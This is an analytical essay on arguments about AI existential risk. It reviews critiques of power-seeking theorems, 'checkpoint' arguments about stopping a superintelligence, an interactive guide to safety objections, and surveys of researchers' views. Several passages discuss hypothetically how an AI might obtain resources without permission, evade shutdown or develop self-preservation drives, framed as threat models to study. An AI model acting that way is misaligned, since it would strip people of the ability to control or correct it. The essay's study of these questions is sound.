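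Thorstad also objects that training does not shuffle values at random. Suppose someone would like to help an old lady across the street and would hate to rob her. In theory, those two values could have been swapped, but few upbringings would produce such a person. Adding blackmail and murder to the list of options creates many more ways to shuffle someone's values into wicked ones, but it doesn't make anyone more likely to commit a crime.

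These are good criticisms of the theorem, and they put the burden of proof on anyone who argues directly from "power is useful" to "AI will take it". They do not refute the memo example, which starts from a particular goal and obstacle rather than counting shuffles, and they do not show that AI will be safe. Thorstad's optimism depends on training giving AI reasonably good values, and the conversation with GPT-4o is weak evidence for that.

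### Checkpoints on the way to disaster

Swoboda and colleagues examine a popular argument that combines several of these objections. According to this argument, before a superintelligence could destroy humanity, people would have to build it, give up control of the resources it needs, automate the whole economy, give it access to weapons of mass destruction and then fail to shut it down. People could intervene at each of these checkpoints.

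The psychologist Steven Pinker's advice about a doomsday computer was "don't build one". Blake Richards and colleagues argued in 2023 that a superintelligence would need people to supply its energy and chips, and so would have reason to keep them alive until machines could run the economy alone. In 2016 Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, asked whether people wouldn't notice if an AI tried to wipe them out, and then turn off the computers. By 2023 he was describing AI as an existential risk, though mainly because of malicious use.

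Swoboda and colleagues doubt that checkpoints would work once a superintelligence exists. By definition, it would be far better than people at planning and persuasion, so it might not need anyone's permission to obtain resources or access. Society might also depend on it so heavily that turning it off would cause widespread disruption. This reply is reasonable for superintelligence, but Gates had asked about AI able to do human jobs. Such a system would be easier to stop, especially while power stations and chip factories still needed human workers.

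Swoboda and colleagues find it more promising to decide not to build a dangerous system, but this requires people to recognise the danger in time and to cooperate. New abilities can appear unexpectedly, developers understand little of how their models work, and competition gives companies a reason to play down risks. No leading lab joined the Future of Life Institute's proposed six-month pause, and Swoboda and colleagues infer that labs are unlikely to hold back later, when there is more money at stake. One failed appeal is limited evidence, because a clear warning might change minds that an open letter did not. But the argument still depends on people recognising opportunities to stop and acting on them, which the existence of checkpoints does not ensure.

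## The interactive guide, and whether answering objections changes minds

Trötzmüller and Gates released "AI Safety Arguments: An Interactive Guide" on 1 February 2023. Readers pick the objections they agree with and read replies. The guide was part of a site that also held Shermohammed's analysis, the transcripts, a reading list and a page on ways to get involved. The launch post, *"AI Risk Discussions" website* (2023), expressed hope that people would forward the site to technical AI researchers. Trötzmüller wrote the guide, with guidance and some text from Gates, and Michael Keenan led work on the site.

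### Two sets of interviews

Most of the guide's objections and replies come from Gates's interviews. The rest come from 22 interviews with sceptical effective altruists, members of a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited money and time. *Why EAs are skeptical about AI Safety* (Trötzmüller, 2022) summarises their arguments.

Trötzmüller interviewed only people who told him that general AI could not plausibly lead to human extinction, leaving aside deliberate misuse, or that effective altruists overrated AI safety as a cause. He recruited them through Reddit, Slack and Facebook, with an invitation that asked for people who thought the concerns were overblown. The interviews therefore can't be used to estimate how common such doubts are among effective altruists. Trötzmüller also did not count how often each argument came up.

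Nine in ten of these sceptics had spent at least ten hours thinking about AI safety, whereas most of the researchers Gates interviewed had never heard of AI alignment. But 55% of the sceptics did no AI work in their jobs.

They made many of the same arguments Gates had heard, but said more about the limits of intelligence. One person compared the world to the weather, which nobody can forecast far ahead, and doubted that even a very clever system could steer events. Others pointed out that an AI would need electricity, chips and money, all of which people control. Another argued that humans have not become more intelligent in the past 10,000 years and owe their power to organising in large groups, so a single superintelligent system could not defeat a whole civilisation.

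The argument about organisation is the most interesting of these, because it plausibly explains where human power comes from. But it depends on the AI acting alone, and software can be copied, so many copies could organise too. The weather comparison is a good reason to doubt any elaborate long-range plan, but the people trying to stop the AI would face the same unpredictability.

The sceptics also questioned how effective altruists spent their money. Some thought talented people were already handling the problem, or that small research institutes would find little without access to the largest models. One compared the prize money for imagining future AI worlds with the number of children's lives it could save. Several suspected the worry came from a few influential thinkers, or from people whose jobs and status depended on it. These objections could be right even if advanced AI is very dangerous.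 The suspicion about motives is a reason to check the arguments carefully, but it isn't evidence that they are wrong.

Trötzmüller had studied AI safety for about 150 hours and already believed the risk was substantial. He found only a few of the arguments convincing and did not meaningfully change his position. He thought some sceptics had never come across existing replies to their arguments. He proposed a library of answers modelled on Skeptical Science, a website that responds to doubts about climate change at several levels of difficulty.

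One reader of his post replied that climate scientists largely agree that humans are causing climate change, but that there is no similar agreement about AI risk. This is a good objection to any format that pairs every doubt with a rebuttal, because such a format can make an open dispute look settled. It suits subjects where experts have settled the main questions.

### One reader's path through the guide

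The guide consists of short linked articles in five chapters:

1. When will generally capable AI systems be developed?
2. The alignment problem
3. Instrumental incentives
4. Threat models (ways in which AI might be dangerous)
5. Pursuing safety work

Suppose a reader opens the chapter on the alignment problem, the topic where the objection about testing came up in the interviews. The chapter presents the argument first and asks whether the reader agrees. The reader disagrees, sees a list of possible objections and chooses "test before deploying". That choice opens a separate article with possible counterarguments, which the reader may skip. The reader can then say whether the counterargument seems plausible, before returning to the start of the chapter to choose another objection or move on.

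The table of contents marks where the reader has agreed and disagreed. Readers can also comment on individual pages, and their comments appear publicly at the end of the guide. The last page summarises the reader's answers and compares them with the average visitor's. At launch, this page did not show how many visitors the average included, so readers could not tell how much weight to give it.

The chapter on threat models is a short interlude with no counterarguments, though Trötzmüller and Gates said they might expand it. This gap matters because many interviewees accepted that an AI might have bad incentives but doubted that the result would be catastrophic, and a chapter on how AI might be dangerous is the natural place to address that doubt.

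### The authors' doubts, and what became of the guide

Trötzmüller and Gates said that they wanted to set out the most common arguments on each side and help readers understand their own views better, not necessarily to convince them. But the format leans towards persuasion, since readers who disagree with a chapter get replies, while those who agree can carry on.

They wrote for AI researchers, but found the text also suited a general audience, because most of the classic arguments require little knowledge of current AI research. Gates liked how clear and comprehensive it was. Trötzmüller liked how it looked, but thought some parts could be more rigorous.

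Trötzmüller and Gates were unsure whether the guide was the best way to talk to people. In a conversation, people can explain exactly what they mean and object to the reply, whereas the guide has them choose from a limited list and then gives them a lot of text arguing against their choice. They worried that this might create resistance in some readers, and might even do more harm than good. They released the guide to effective altruists and alignment researchers first, to gather feedback before showing it to a wider audience.

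They also offered the material to others, and gave permission to reuse it to Stampy, a project building a comprehensive set of questions and answers about AI safety. The software turned a specially marked-up Google document into an interactive site, so people could have used it for guides on other subjects, such as biosecurity.

The guide was paid for by the AI Safety Field Building Hub, which Gates had started in July 2022 with a grant from the FTX Future Fund. The hub's money was already running out when the guide appeared, and by early February 2023 it was finishing its projects and closing down, according to *Retrospective on the AI Safety Field Building Hub*. The interviews later moved to the website of Arkose, an organisation that Gates led until Victoria Brook took over. Arkose held one-on-one calls with experienced machine-learning professionals and helped them get involved in safety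 research. It closed in June 2025 for lack of funding, but an archived copy of its *Interviews* page still lists the guide with the report and transcripts.

### What the interviewees reported afterwards

The best evidence on whether answering objections changes minds comes from the interviews themselves. At the end of July 2022, five to six months after the conversations, Gates emailed 86 of the 97 interviewees to ask for permission to publish, leaving out the 11 who had already agreed. Gates also asked whether the interview had had a lasting effect on their beliefs and whether it had caused them to take any new action in their work. Of the 82 who replied, 42 (51%) reported a lasting effect and 12 (15%) a new action.

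Fifty-eight people had also said, during the interview, whether they had changed their mind on anything. Twenty-four said yes, 22 said no and 12 gave ambiguous answers. In *Predicting research interest in AI alignment*, Gates calls the resulting figure of 41% inflated. Gates had tended not to ask people who seemed unlikely to have changed their minds, especially if they seemed frustrated, and had asked explicitly only in later interviews. If nobody else changed their mind, the share would be 24 of 97, or about 25%.

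This problem affects the follow-up figures much less, because 95% of those contacted replied. But the question about beliefs did not cover which way they had moved. A lasting effect was less common among respondents who had at some point called the alignment argument valid (21 of 47) than among the others (21 of 35). Shermohammed suggests that even unconvinced people found the discussion interesting. A lasting effect could also mean that someone had found better reasons for their doubts. Of the 19 respondents who had said in the interview that their mind had not changed, seven later reported a lasting effect.

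All of these answers are also self-reports to Gates, who conducted the interviews, so some people may have said yes out of politeness. Gates was encouraged that those who said they had changed their minds were more likely to report a lasting effect months later (a rank correlation of 0.49 among 50 people). This suggests that the first answers were informative, but the correlation would also appear if some people were more inclined than others to say yes to Gates.

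Beliefs about AI were probably also shifting for other reasons in the spring of 2022, when several striking new models came out. Without a control group of similar researchers who had talked to Gates about something else, nobody can say how much of the change came from the interview. The participants' own opinions on this are useful, but people often misjudge what has influenced them.

Thirteen people had said in the interview that they might be interested in alignment research. Eleven of them answered the later question about new actions, and, surprisingly, all eleven said they had taken none. Of the 28 respondents who had said they would not work on alignment, seven reported a new action. The other five people who reported one had given no usable answer about working on alignment.

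Chance could explain much of this. If each of the eleven had been as likely to act as the average respondent, the probability that none of them would act would be about 17%. If they had been as likely to act as the group that had said no, it would be about 4%, but Shermohammed and Gates compared so many groups that a few such results are to be expected.

There are other possible explanations. Almost all of the 13 had said they would first need to learn more, or would need a specific research question or some incentive. Gates suspected that people thought they were being asked whether their current research left room for a related project. Someone without that room could still act in other ways, such as getting a colleague involved. Gates concluded that researchers need concrete problems close to their existing work more than general philosophical arguments. That seems sensible, but these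 numbers are too small to establish it.

The interview results do not transfer easily to the guide. In *Transcripts of interviews with AI researchers*, Gates thought it had helped that they came across as friendly, knew the arguments and had a Stanford position. A web page can contain the same arguments, but only an interviewer can notice when someone is annoyed or has misunderstood. The guide's plausibility votes would not settle whether it changes minds, because visitors chose to come and voted immediately after reading the reply.

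Arkose's calls provide some later evidence about the effects of conversation. Between December 2023 and June 2025, Arkose spoke to 311 machine-learning professionals, for 37 minutes on average. About half gave feedback immediately afterwards, and 78% of those said the call had sped up their involvement in AI safety. If the call did nothing for those who gave no feedback, the share of all participants would be about 41%.

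But only 2.3% of the people Arkose contacted by email responded, so those who took a call were probably more curious than most. The calls also covered jobs, funding and research directions suited to the person. The calls are better evidence that a conversation can help interested people get started than that it can win over sceptics. Arkose's staff could only guess why funders had turned it down, but they mentioned the risk that poor outreach makes senior researchers less interested. Trötzmüller and Gates had feared something similar about the guide.

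### A survey built on the objections

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, turned the objections from Gates's interviews into a survey. Field used the language model Claude to extract the main objections and counterarguments from 42 of the interviews, then rewrote the nine leading ones as statements that people could agree or disagree with. The survey defined AGI as AI that does better research in science, technology, engineering and mathematics than the best human scientists.

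Field emailed 1,090 people, mostly researchers with papers at the NeurIPS conference, and got 111 responses (about 10%). Most of the safety researchers in the sample came from a fellowship in Cambridge that Field also attended. People with strong views on AI safety may have been more likely to respond, so the percentages are weak evidence about the field as a whole.

The table gives the share who agreed with each statement and the average answer in each group, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

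| Statement, shortened | Agreed | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 42% | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Some AIs, now or in future, may have welfare that matters | 57% | 4.29 | 3.29 | 3.21 |
| Existing machine-learning approaches can produce AGI | 27% | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
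| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn AIs off if they behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AIs | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 17% | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

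The nine averages for safety researchers are all multiples of one-seventh, so they probably come from just seven people and should be read with caution.

At least 19% of respondents must have given answers that seem to conflict, since 77% thought researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and 42% thought AGI was too distant to worry about. These people may have had in mind catastrophes caused by AI that falls short of AGI, including through misuse, or they may have thought that a few specialists should worry on everyone's behalf. Either way, the 77% figure doesn't show that most respondents accepted the argument Gates had put to researchers. The statements also omit two of the better objections from the interviews, that alignment need not be perfect and that humans are misaligned too.

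Field found that the answers tended to form two clusters. People with the "controllable tool" view thought AIs would have no goals of their own, people could turn them off, and others overstated the risks. People with the "uncontrollable agent" view expected self-preservation drives and wanted researchers to be concerned. Field describes these as two distinct worldviews, but the diagram of the clusters includes correlations as low as 0.25, so many respondents must have held a mixture of views. A gradual range of opinion could also produce the same pattern.

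### Whether sceptics are just unfamiliar with the arguments

Field suggests that some scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with safety research than from disagreement with it. Of the respondents who knew "scalable oversight" (methods for supervising AI systems more capable than people) fairly well, 15% agreed that people can always turn an AI off, compared with 41% of the others. If unfamiliarity is the cause, explaining the arguments, as the guide does, would be a good way to reduce scepticism.

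According to Field's abstract, 21% of respondents "had heard of" instrumental convergence, the idea behind Gates's question about shutdown. In the detailed results, however, 21% is the share who knew the idea well or fairly well. Another 63% had either never heard of it or *only* heard of it, and the remaining 16% or so knew a little about it. At least 37% had therefore heard of it, plus however many of the 63% knew the name. The figure for the statement about catastrophic risks also differs slightly, at 78% in the abstract and 77% in the table.

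Even with the figures corrected, concern about AI could lead to familiarity with the terms, rather than the reverse. People who already worry about AI have more reason to read about it, and the safety researchers in the sample were both worried and familiar with the terms. A person can also understand the off-switch problem well without knowing the phrase "instrumental convergence".

Field's reading test comes closer to measuring cause and effect because it randomly assigned each person one of four texts. Three warned about technology: an excerpt by the AI researcher Stuart Russell on alignment, an essay by Bill Joy mainly about technologies other than AI, and a dramatic near-future scenario by Leopold Aschenbrenner. The fourth, a *WIRED* article about blocking malicious uses of AI, served as the comparison and mentioned neither AGI nor existential risk. People rated the nine statements before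 and after reading.

Respondents liked Russell's excerpt best, and concern rose slightly after the readings, but Field found no statistically significant effect. Field takes the small shifts as a sign that people's worldviews are robust, but the test was too small to show that. Only 87 people, about 22 per text, got past the reading to the last part of the survey. Answers varied enough that a gap of a third of a point between two groups of that size could easily arise by chance, so the survey could have missed a modest but real effect.

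The test also left out the feature that Trötzmüller and Gates had hoped would help, because everyone in a group read the same text, whatever their objection. One respondent complained that the reading naively projected trends into the future, but had no way to pursue the point. The guide would at least have let that person look for a matching objection. We still don't know whether the reply would have persuaded them. Finding out would require randomly assigning sceptics to the guide or to an unrelated text, then asking about their beliefs again months later.
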